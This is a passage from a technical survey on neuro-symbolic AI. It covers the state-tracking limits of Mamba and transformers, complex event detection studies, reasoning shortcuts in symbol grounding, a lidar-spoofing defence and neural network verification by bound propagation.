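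Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4, with a fixed number of layers, cannot track the five cups over sequences of every length unless two complexity classes, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. Most theorists believe NC¹ is larger, though nobody has proved it. Everything these models compute can be reproduced by the constant-depth circuits of TC⁰, but tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Roughly, the difficulty is that a Mamba layer multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor, and the order of these multiplications doesn't affect the result. Transformers have the same limit, but an ordinary recurrent network doesn't, because it applies a nonlinear function at every step.

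The same paper tested this on three artificial worlds with 60 possible states each. A single-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. In the two worlds where the order of updates matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

These results make only a limited case for automata and temporal logic, because LTLf cannot describe the five cups or even the light switch. In the automaton for any LTLf rule, repeating the same input must eventually stop changing the state. The driving automaton meets this condition, since it stays in *alert* for as long as a tired driver keeps going slowly. The light switch does not, because every press changes its state. An engineer can draw a two-state automaton for the switch by hand, but no LTLf formula translates into it.

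*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) proves that Mamba-type networks with fixed-precision arithmetic can follow every rule that LTLf can express. The proof uses the past-only version of LTLf, which has the same expressive power. It evaluates a formula from the inside out, so deeper formulas need more layers. The request rule needs only one stored number. An acknowledgement sets it to 0, a request without an acknowledgement sets it to 1, and any other step multiplies it by exactly 1, so it is still correct after a million steps. The proof shows that such weights exist, but leaves open whether training finds them or ends up with a multiplier like 0.99, which would make the stored number fade.

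Transformers do worse. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) combines earlier results to show that transformers with mostly fixed-precision arithmetic can follow only some of the rules in temporal logic. The survey's criticism of attention therefore has a theoretical basis, but it doesn't apply to every end-to-end agent.

### New architectures and the evidence from 2026

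Researchers responded to the negative results by changing how the state updates. Multiplying a number by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink it but never change its sign. If the factor can also be −1, the number can alternate between 1 and −1 with each press of the switch, which solves parity. Grazzi and colleagues used this idea in 2025. According to the summary in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), they showed that linear recurrent networks with only positive factors cannot solve parity at finite precision, while products of suitable update matrices can handle any pattern that a finite automaton can.

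DeltaNet changes its state along one direction at a time. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that letting the factors that scale the state range over [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1] makes it possible to track both parity and permutations. A factor of −1 along one direction is a reflection, and so is swapping two cups, because the swap reverses the sign of the difference between their contents and changes nothing else. *DeltaProduct* (2025) allows several such updates per step. Its networks, trained on sequences of 3 to 40 steps, did better than DeltaNet on test sequences of up to 256 steps.

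Mamba-3 instead uses complex numbers, so an update can rotate part of the state. For example, half a turn can represent flipping a switch, and a twelfth of a turn can represent advancing a clock by an hour. Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3 solves arithmetic tasks of this kind almost perfectly, while Mamba-2 does no better than guessing. Because rotations in a plane give the same result in any order, *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) adds a reflection, which improved tracking of five-object permutations and of a simulated shell game.

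The most direct long-context evidence comes from StateBench, a benchmark introduced in November 2026 in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. It has four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, variables keep their first value. At the second, which corresponds to temporal logic, a new value can overwrite the old one. At the third, variables change by adding to themselves, and at the fourth, they swap values.

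Small networks trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates were tested on sequences of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design related to Mamba, kept perfect accuracy on the first three levels. Transformers learned the overwriting level at the training lengths, but the better variant stayed accurate only up to about ten times those lengths. Training can therefore produce lasting memory, at least for tidy synthetic text and with the right architecture.

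The same benchmark tested commercial language models without special training: Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6. All did well on the two easier levels, but on the two harder ones their accuracy fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Open models with seven billion parameters reached only about 90 per cent on overwriting, and their scores depended on whether the same puzzle appeared as plain text or as spreadsheet cells. An agent can work around such limits by writing the current state to a file after each event and reading it back before the next, so that it handles one update at a time, as an automaton does.

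### What an automaton keeps, and what it costs

The driving automaton has three states, so it needs only two bits of memory to store its current state. This remains true after a full day of operation, when it has processed 864,000 images at ten images a second. The length of training sequences doesn't limit how long it can run, and its state is correct if its inputs are.

The automaton keeps only its current state and discards everything else. In the *alert* state, it has no record of whether tiredness or a blocked road put it there, or how long ago. An investigator can't recover that information later unless someone had written a rule that needed it. A transformer's context, while it lasts, contains details that nobody expected to need.

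An automaton cannot count without a limit. An engineer who wants a separate acknowledgement for each request, which the request rule doesn't demand, must count the outstanding requests. Counting up to 100 takes 101 states, plus one for overflow, and no finite number of states is enough if there is no cap. A network with fixed-precision numbers has the same limit, since a fixed number of bits can take only finitely many values. Alsmann and colleagues prove that Mamba-type networks can count over a whole sequence if their precision grows with the logarithm of its length, so in principle a learned memory can do more than an automaton here.

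The number of states can also grow doubly exponentially. In the worst case, an LTLf formula of length n needs an automaton with on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. One simple rule that causes this growth is "the situation at the last step has occurred before", where a situation is the full combination of true and false symbols. The formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of symbols. But any step could be the last, so the automaton's state has to record the set of all situations so far. With the three symbols from the driving example, there are 8 situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. With five symbols, there are 32 situations and about 4.3 billion sets. With ten, the number of sets has more than 300 digits.

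This explosion in the number of states matters when a method handles every state explicitly, as NeSyA does when it assigns each one a probability. A program that only monitors the five-symbol rule needs just 32 bits, one for each situation, and never has to list the 4.3 billion states. Rules in past-only form are also convenient to monitor, because the program can keep one bit for each part of the formula. The driving rule needs two bits, one for whether the driver was tired or the road blocked at the last step, and one for whether a violation has already happened. Most practical rules are far from the worst case, but an engineer can't tell from a formula's length alone whether a particular rule is.

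### Two studies with opposite results

Mani Srivastava's group at UCLA tested both kinds of memory on complex event detection. A complex event is a pattern of simple activities spread over minutes or hours, such as using the toilet and then eating without washing one's hands. The system must report the event as soon as the pattern is complete, using only what it has sensed so far.

Han and Srivastava (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Neural and Neuro-symbolic Approaches*, built a simulator of daily routines with nine activities, including walking, eating, brushing teeth and washing hands. For each 5-second window, it inserted a real sound clip and real motion data from a smartwatch, so a 5-minute recording had 60 windows. The labels marked three types of event: poor hygiene after using the toilet, eating without first washing hands, and brushing teeth for less than two minutes. An automaton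 for each type produced these labels from the true activities.

All the competing systems used the same pretrained network to turn sound and motion into features. The hybrid then used a classifier to name the activity in each window, with 91 per cent accuracy, and passed those names to the automata that had produced the labels. The neural competitors had to learn the event patterns from 10,000 labelled recordings.

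The hybrid's average F1 score over the three event types was 0.83, compared with 0.30 for the best neural systems, both of which used transformers, and zero for an LSTM. The transformers detected most events, but they tended to flag a run of consecutive windows when only one was correct. On short brushing, the transformer that worked directly from sensor features detected 94 per cent of the events, but only a tenth of its detections were correct.

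Han, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They kept the 5-second windows and the 10,000 training recordings but used ten event types, such as starting work after using the toilet without 20 consecutive seconds of handwashing, or beginning at least three typing sessions within a minute. The test recordings came from a person absent from the training data and lasted 5, 15 or 30 minutes. The 15- and 30-minute recordings had longer activities and wider gaps between the relevant ones. The activity classifier was now 95 per cent accurate.

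This time an end-to-end Mamba model with 1.8 million parameters came first, ahead of the hybrid, even though the hybrid again contained the exact automata that had produced the labels. Mamba trained only on 5-minute recordings, and its F1 score was 0.92 at 5 minutes, 0.82 at 15 and 0.75 at 30. It needed a lot of data to reach these scores. With 2,000 training recordings, it scored 0.79, 0.68 and 0.55.

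The 2025 study also tested five language models of the time, though these results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were given the true activities, so they did not have to perceive anything, and there were only three event types. After seeing three worked examples, the best model, o3-mini, returned the required 60 labels in 44 per cent of cases. In those cases its F1 score was 0.50. It was much better at detecting whether an event had occurred at any point in the five minutes, with a score of 0.89. The StateBench results suggest that current models would do far better, though that benchmark uses different tasks.

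### Why the correct rules lost

Han and colleagues blame the classifier's mistakes. With 95 per cent accuracy per window, the chance of classifying all 60 windows in a recording correctly is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, if errors are independent.

| Length | Windows | Expected misreadings | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 3 | 4.6% |
| 15 minutes | 180 | 9 | 0.01% |
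| 30 minutes | 360 | 18 | about 1 in 100 million |

The classifier would need to be about 99.9 per cent accurate to get every window right in 95 per cent of 5-minute recordings. This assumes that errors are independent, which is fair here because the simulator assembled each recording from separate clips. In a real bathroom, successive windows share the same tap and background noise, so errors would cluster. More recordings would then be free of errors, and the rest would contain more.

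Some misreadings are harmless, such as mistaking walking for sitting when the rule is about brushing teeth. But a rule that needs several correct readings in a row can fail on a single error. Twenty seconds of handwashing fill four windows, and the chance that the classifier reads all four correctly is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent. So if someone washes for exactly 20 seconds and then starts typing, the automaton registers an interrupted wash and reports a violation about one time in five. Its perfect memory doesn't help, because it stores misreadings along with correct readings. One misreading could make the driving automaton reject a trace permanently. The UCLA automata reset after each detection, which limits the effect of an error.

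Compounding errors explain why the hybrid falls short of a perfect score, but they can't fully explain the reversal. In 2024 the classifier was worse, with only a 0.35 per cent chance of getting 60 windows right, and the hybrid still won. The neural competitors changed most. The 2024 study had no Mamba model, and its LSTM, which scored zero, was smaller and trained with a simpler optimisation method than the one that came second in 2025. The 2024 result therefore reflects poorly trained competitors more than the limits of neural memory. The set of events also changed, so scores from the two years are not directly comparable.

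As a control, the 2025 study also trained neural networks, including Mamba, on the classifier's activity names instead of the sensor features. These networks had no hand-written rules, but they also did worse than the end-to-end networks. This suggests that the activity names are a main source of the lower performance. For each window, the classifier reduces 128 numbers to one of nine names, so a near tie between washing and drinking becomes "drinking".

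### Separating memory from perception

A follow-up from the same group, Han, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision*, comes closer to answering which kind of memory is better. The researchers trained a Mamba-based network on 40,000 synthetic sequences of activity names, with labels from the automata, so that it learned to imitate the rules. They could then give the imitation and the real automata exactly the same input. The scores are F1:

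| Input | Reasoner | 5 min | 15 min | 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activities | automata | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True activities | trained network | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Classifier's output, 5% wrong | automata | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Classifier's output, 5% wrong | trained network | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The automata score 1 on true activities because they define the right answer. The trained network matches them on sequences of the length it trained on, but falls to 0.76 on longer ones. Since there are no perception errors here, the drop is a failure of learned memory, or at least of learned rules applied beyond their training length, and it supports the survey's criticism.

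With the classifier's errors, the order reverses at 5 and 15 minutes, with the network ahead, and the two are level at 30 minutes. The network tolerates some misreadings that cause an automaton to fail, but its weaker memory over longer periods cancels this advantage. Its tolerance also depends on the kind of error. When the researchers replaced 5 per cent of the true activities with random wrong ones, the network scored 0.57 at 5 minutes, compared with 0.78 with the classifier's mistakes.

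The follow-up also weakens the case for Mamba in particular. In its main test, events could overlap and the 2-second windows didn't line up with the clips. With 10,000 training recordings, Mamba scored 0.75, 0.55 and 0.46 at the three lengths, and an LSTM did equally well. A transformer with standard position encoding fell from 0.61 to 0.16. Pretraining a Mamba-based system on the synthetic sequences raised its 30-minute score to 0.51, the best result but still low for a system that has to be reliable.

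### What might repair the hybrid

The simplest fix is to smooth the activity names before the automaton reads them, for example by giving each window the majority name among itself and its two neighbours. During one steady activity, a smoothed name is wrong only if at least two of those three windows are wrong. With independent errors of 5 per cent, the chance that all 60 names are right rises from 4.6 to about 77 per cent. However, smoothing adds a delay of one window and erases any activity that lasts for only one window, such as flushing a toilet.

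A rule can also be written to tolerate brief classifier errors. In the 2025 study, the rule about short brushing waits 10 seconds before it treats brushing as finished. Without that wait, the classifier would break up 71 per cent of two-minute sessions by misreading at least one of their 24 windows. If it takes two misreadings in a row to end a session, the figure is below 6 per cent. The 2024 results fit this pattern. The brushing rule there had the same 10-second allowance, and the hybrid detected short brushing perfectly. The hybrid found only 28 per cent of the events for the toilet rule, and Han and Srivastava suspect that a single mistake about washing or walking was enough to cause a wrong result. Brushing may also be easier to recognise.

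Smoothing at an earlier stage is less promising. In the follow-up study, mixing the features of neighbouring windows before classification made the hybrid much worse, although a little mixing helped most of the neural systems.

Han and colleagues found only marginal improvements from a probabilistic version of the automata in the 2025 study, although passing on probabilities, as NeSyA does, should help by preserving near ties. They left this version out of the reported comparison for that reason and because it was complicated to design and needed expert knowledge. In the follow-up, a probabilistic version performed poorly. It reset an automaton whenever the probability of a completed event passed a threshold, which brings back the drawbacks of rounding.

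Another possible reason is that a hybrid may lack information about how activities usually continue. Suppose that a person washes for 20 seconds, and the classifier gives "washing" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.45 and 0.9 in four five-second windows, favouring "drinking" in the third. If the system uses only the most likely label in each window, it concludes that the person stopped washing. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 33 per cent chance of a full wash, so a violation still appears more likely. The multiplication again assumes independence over time, but people rarely stop for five seconds to drink and then go on washing. If washing is 20 times as likely as drinking in a window between two washing windows, the 0.45 becomes 0.94 and the chance of a full wash rises to 69 per cent. A hybrid must be given this information, for example through a model of how long activities usually last,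 whereas an end-to-end network can learn it from its training recordings.

The classifiers in the UCLA hybrids were also trained separately, on short labelled clips, so the rules never helped to correct the perception network. An earlier paper, *A Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Complex Event Processing* (Roig Vilamala, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), connected a sound classifier to probabilistic rules and trained it through them, using only labels for when complex events began and ended. The events were repetitions of the same city sound within a few seconds. With the shortest time window, the hybrid detected 52 per cent of these patterns correctly, compared with 18 per cent for a purely neural system. The hybrid also learned to identify 64 per cent of the individual sounds without having labels for them. However, the purely neural system was a feedforward network, without the kind of memory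 that LSTMs and Mamba have. None of the three UCLA studies included a hybrid trained through its rules, so they don't show whether an end-to-end Mamba model would outperform one.

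## How can one tell whether the learned symbols mean what the rules assume?

A perception network trained through the rules, with one label per sequence, gets no labels that directly tie its symbols to their names. An engineer may call one of the network's outputs *pedestrian*, but training does not use the name, and the output comes to stand for whatever makes the final answers right. The link between a symbol and what it stands for in the world is called its grounding, and a proof over symbols assumes that this link is correct. If the network turns *pedestrian* on for red lights and not for people, a proof that the car always brakes when *pedestrian* is true guarantees only that it brakes for red lights.

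### Two symbols swapped

The usual example comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). A car must stop exactly when the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road, and the training labels are only "stop" or "go". Later, someone reuses the trained network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens if the network has learned the symbols for "red light" and "pedestrian" the wrong way round.

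| In the scene | Symbols reported | Car's answer | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| red light | *pedestrian* | stop | go | stop |
| pedestrian | *red light* | stop | stop | go |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The car gets all four answers right, so the training loss is as low as it would be with the correct symbols. More images of the same four kinds would not raise it. The ambulance, however, waits at an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian.

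An engineer who notices the swap can rename the outputs. Renaming doesn't work if the network has merged the symbols, for example by reporting a red light for both pedestrians and red lights. *Pedestrian* is then never true, so in an emergency the ambulance doesn't stop for pedestrians.

The driving rule that Manginas and colleagues used has the same weakness, because it treats *tired* and *blocked* alike. A network could swap the two symbols and still classify every sequence correctly.

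As long as the rule stays the same, swapping two symbols does no harm on the road, because the answers are as accurate as before and still comply with the rule as written. The swap becomes a problem when someone reuses the symbols under another rule, proves something about them, or reads them as an explanation. For example, a car that stopped for a child would report that it stopped for a red light.

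### Counting the wrong readings

Let *g* be the true values of the symbols in a scene, β(*g*) the answer that the rules derive from them, and α(*g*) the values that the network reports. A reasoning shortcut is a mapping α that gets some symbol values wrong but still satisfies β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that satisfy this equation for every such *g*, minus one for the correct mapping. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that this count is exact if the image determines the symbols, the symbols determine the answer, and the network always reports definite values.

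In the car example, only one combination of symbols means "go", so the network has to report it correctly. Three combinations mean "stop", and the network can report each of them as any of the three. That makes 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If we add a third symbol for a green light and a rule that the car can go only on green, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", which makes 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings.

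The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) shows that if two combinations of symbols lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough to learn any mapping, at least one shortcut exists, even with unlimited and error-free data. Switching from probabilities to fuzzy logic doesn't help, because all the common ways of applying the rules agree when the symbols are definitely true or false. The survey also includes a theorem that, for systems that calculate with probabilities, a shortcut count of zero means any network that fits the answers perfectly must have the right grounding.

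Limiting what the network can learn reduces the number of shortcuts. Suppose the label says only whether two binary digits differ. A network that processes both digits together has 15 shortcuts. If the same network is applied to each digit separately, the only shortcut is swapping 0 and 1, which van Krieken and colleagues observed. If the label instead gives the sum of the digits, this network has no shortcuts, because two zeros and two ones no longer have the same label.

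Temporal rules have shortcuts too. The survey describes a game in which an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem before a door, while avoiding lava. The agent can reach the pickaxe and the gem in either order, so it can confuse them and still win. Umili and colleagues counted the shortcuts in LTLf tasks common in reinforcement learning and found extremely high numbers.

Engineers can look for shortcuts before they train anything. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give an example in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, with four kinds of image that should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. If each image must get a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules. Fixing the second image as 1 leaves two of them (the paper gives four, which is the number if images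 may share a digit). Labelling the first image as well leaves only the intended assignment.

Takemura and colleagues show that it isn't enough to test whether the rules still hold after swapping any two symbols, since some rules exclude every swap but allow three or more symbols to rotate. Their program searches for alternative assignments and, if it finds any, adds constraints until only the intended one is left. They also prove that deciding whether a shortcut exists is coNP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every set of rules.

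A clean result from such a program means that the labels and rules are enough to determine the symbols, but not that a particular network has learned them. The most direct way to check is to label the symbols in a sample of images by hand and compare them with the network's. Images with pedestrians show how often the network misses one, and images without them show how often it raises a false alarm. Where nobody can supply such labels, the survey suggests training several networks and comparing their symbols. If the networks disagree, there is a shortcut, but there may be one even if they agree.

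### What the remedies achieve

Adding a second task can remove most shortcuts. In the car example, training on the ambulance's answers as well would cut the 26 shortcuts to three, all of which concern only whether the light is red when a pedestrian is present. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a few pairs of handwritten digits. A system that learned only to add the digits got almost every sum right, with an F1 score of 99.5 out of 100, but its score for recognising the digits was 0.0. When it had to predict both the sum and the product, its digit score rose to 99.8. It is hard, though, to find a second task that separates the right symbols and has labels.

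Labelling some of the symbols directly is not always enough to give them the right meanings. In another experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and a network could exchange even and odd digits without getting a sum wrong. DeepProbLog scored 0.1 on the digits. Adding some digit labels did not change the score, and neither did a penalty that encouraged the network to use all the digits equally often. Using both raised the score to 88.0, and also requiring the network to be able to redraw the image from its symbols raised it to 96.2.

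The most realistic test used BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 symbols and four possible actions. The scores are F1:

| Training of DeepProbLog | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the penalty for uneven use of symbols | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Symbol labels greatly improved the symbols but made the actions slightly worse. Shortcuts don't explain all of the remaining error. The system also made ordinary mistakes, as its action score of about 70 shows, and some of the dataset's symbol labels were wrong. But without symbol labels, the network produced a single combination of symbols for many different scenes, which is typical of a shortcut. In the survey's comparison, four remedies had results on this dataset, and none removed every shortcut.

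One of those four, from Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), gives the network a few labelled examples of each symbol and makes it classify new images by their similarity to these. According to Marconato and colleagues, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does, provided that images of the same symbol form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation. Images of digits cluster this way more readily than images of pedestrians in traffic. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead change how the network and the rules are connected, by encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix. They conclude that this connection is critical to reducing shortcuts.

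Other methods leave the shortcuts in place and try to make the system uncertain about the affected symbols. BEARS, for example, trains five to ten networks and rewards them for finding different groundings that all fit the labels. If half the networks have swapped *pedestrian* and *red light*, their average probability for each of the two is 0.5 in a scene with only a pedestrian, while *green light*, on which they agree, stays close to 0 or 1. The ambulance could respond to this uncertainty by slowing down or calling for help. People can also use the uncertainty to choose which symbols to label first. In experiments, this took fewer labels than choosing by an ordinary system's confidence. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better results from a single network, which fills in the symbols step by step so that each can depend on the others.

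### Checking a detection against its surroundings

Even a well-grounded network can misread a scene, and an attacker can cause such errors. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, study an attack on vehicles that combine a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The attacker alters the lidar data so that another vehicle seems nearer or farther away along the camera's line of sight. The two sensors still seem to agree, because the vehicle's false position covers almost the same part of the camera image. In one example, the attacker can shift a car's apparent position by more than 40 metres while the overlap between the two detections stays above 0.9 out of 1.

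The defence compares relations between objects as well as the objects themselves. A foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) turns the camera image into a scene graph, a list of statements such as "the van is in front of the truck". Simple geometric rules produce a second graph from the lidar positions. A program then matches the objects in the two graphs and looks for relations that differ.

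The detailed test used a simulated street with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. Without an attack, the two graphs agreed. After the researchers moved the van in the lidar data, the van's relation to the truck differed between the graphs, which exposed the attack.

Hallyburton and Pajic call this a feasibility study, and one scene cannot show how often the check would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. A van alone on an empty road has no nearby objects to compare it with, and a small shift may leave every relation unchanged. The check also depends on the foundation model to judge depth from a flat image. The check could expose some shortcuts, for example when an object labelled "red light" walks across the road, but only if someone has written down where red lights are normally found.

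### Acting only on confident symbols

A planner can also avoid relying on doubtful symbols. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) describes such a system for a simulated robot arm that stacks household objects. Its perception network assigns a probability to statements such as "the cup is on the box". The planner treats a statement as true if its probability is above 0.7 and as false if it is below 0.3. If a statement that matters for the plan falls in between, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then looks again.

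The robot completed 94, 90 and 88 per cent of its attempts at three stacking tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The best competing planner completed 86, 78 and 76 per cent. In a separate test, the system succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts with the extra looks and 78 per cent without them, a difference of only five attempts out of 50. Two conventional planners in the same test received the true symbols and succeeded in 94 and 86 per cent of attempts, so a similar gap can arise without any difference in perception.

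Wu and Yu also state an optimality guarantee. Their planner uses A*, a standard search method that finds the best plan if it never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. But A* searches a description of the table that includes only statements with a high enough probability, so the plan is optimal, in their words, "within the space of certain predicates". If the network is 90 per cent sure that the cup is on the box but is wrong, the planner will find the best plan for the wrong arrangement of objects. It can also miss the best plan for the real arrangement if that plan depends on a true statement to which the network gives a probability of only 0.6.

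Such errors are likely to be common. When the network classified one object as being on another, using a cut-off of 0.5, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. The planner uses a stricter threshold, so a larger share of the statements it accepts should be true, but the chance of an error still grows when a plan relies on several statements.

The threshold has no proof behind it either. The paper derives a formula for the best value, approximately 1/*b*, and says that the measured *b* of 4.73 gives 0.73. In fact 1/4.73 is 0.21, so the case for 0.7 comes from the experiments. (Conformal prediction, which sets such thresholds from past errors, would at least control how often the truth is missed.)

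Wu and Yu also prove that the planner's uncertainty falls below the required level after a limited number of looks. On average, each look reduced it by 29 per cent, so an initial uncertainty of 0.5 would fall to about 0.25 after two. But this is the network's own uncertainty. A network that has swapped two symbols may be just as sure of the wrong symbol from every angle, so looking again would not correct the swap. Wu and Yu trained their network on the true symbols from the simulator, which makes a swap unlikely, but a network trained only through its rules lacks that protection.

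### Do foundation models solve the problem?

Shortcuts arise because the network learns what its symbols mean from the final answers. A foundation model has already learned what "pedestrian" means from captioned images, so an engineer can prompt it for the symbols and pass them to the rules without further training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues for this approach and compares it with Scallop, which trains a perception network through a program. On CLEVR, a set of images of simple geometric objects, both approaches sometimes misjudged an object's size. Scallop still reached the right answer because its errors did not affect the program's output. The paper attributes most of Scallop's advantage in accuracy to wrong symbols that lead to right answers, which it calls symbol hallucination.

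Marconato and colleagues find the idea plausible, since training on so many captions resembles two of the remedies, symbol labels and additional tasks. They also urge caution, because foundation models in two 2025 studies failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. Today's models are much newer, so those failures may no longer be typical. Foundation models could also be used to label training images, but the network would then learn any mistakes in the labels.

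Foundation models probably make a system much less likely to swap *pedestrian* and *red light*. They don't settle finer questions, such as whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, and a rule about pedestrians depends on the answer. Hand-labelled samples are still needed to check how a model classifies such cases. Developers can also build an end-to-end agent on the same foundation model, so better grounding is not exclusive to hybrids.

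## Do symbolic rules make a neural network easier to verify?

Hand-labelled samples show how a perception network performs on those images, but not on slightly different ones, and changes too small for a person to notice can alter its output. Neural network verification addresses this by proving a property for a whole region of images at once. Advocates of hybrid systems hope that symbolic rules will help, since "brake at a red light" is a more meaningful property to prove than a statement about pixels. So far, rules have made it easier to state what should be proved, but the proofs are no easier because most of the difficulty lies in the network.

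### Robustness around one image

Suppose a network f correctly finds a pedestrian in an image x. The network is robust at x within a distance ε if it gives the same answer for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε. In symbols, f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any pixel value. All the pixel values may change at once, some increasing and others decreasing.

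A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. To prove robustness, a verifier has to show that the correct answer's score stays above all the others for every image in the region. A single misclassified image there (a counterexample) disproves robustness, and testing can sometimes find one.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact checking is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for every network. Checking is hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron for each clause, the network can count the false clauses, and a few extra neurons can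 rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Some input then brings the count to zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

The annual verification competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 tools solved all of them. Because verification is NP-hard, some networks will probably be too difficult for any method, but many others can still be manageable.

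Trained networks are hard to verify because of the number of possible cases. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern the whole network reduces to a linear formula. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰.

### Bound propagation on three neurons

Bound propagation avoids listing these cases by pushing ranges of values through the network. Consider a toy pedestrian detector that looks at two pixels, with brightness a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

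- h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
- h₂ = ReLU(a − b)
- m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The detector reports a pedestrian when m is positive. Here h₁ is 0.9, h₂ is 0.1 and m is 0.3. If ε is 0.1, a can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and b from 0.3 to 0.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron in turn. The sum a + b lies between 0.7 and 1.1, so h₁ does too. The difference a − b lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. The lower bound for m is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1. Because this bound is negative, the method can't prove that the detector is robust.

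The detector is in fact robust. The calculation combined the smallest h₁, which requires a = 0.4, with the largest h₂, which requires a = 0.6. Linear bound propagation reduces this error by carrying formulas in a and b through the network instead of numbers. ReLU is not linear, but for a − b between −0.1 and 0.3, its output is at most 0.75(a − b) + 0.075. Replacing h₂ with this bound gives m ≥ 0.25a + 1.75b − 0.575. The right-hand side is always at least 0.05, which completes the proof.

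If linear bounds are also too loose, a tool can split the problem into two cases at a neuron, a strategy called branch and bound. When a is at least b, h₂ equals a − b, so m is 2b − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. When a is less than b, h₂ is 0, so m is a + b − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. The true minimum is therefore 0.1. Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time remains exponential.

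All three calculations are sound, meaning that their bounds always hold. A sound method never proves anything false, but it can fail to prove something true, as interval propagation did here. Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network twice, which makes it attractive for large networks, but its errors tend to build up from layer to layer.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

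The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without splitting found only 544 proofs, partly because some benchmark designers had already removed the problems that such bounds can solve.

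The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counter-examples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photos, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Full-size photos (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
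| Small photos, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The original verification runs on the aircraft networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

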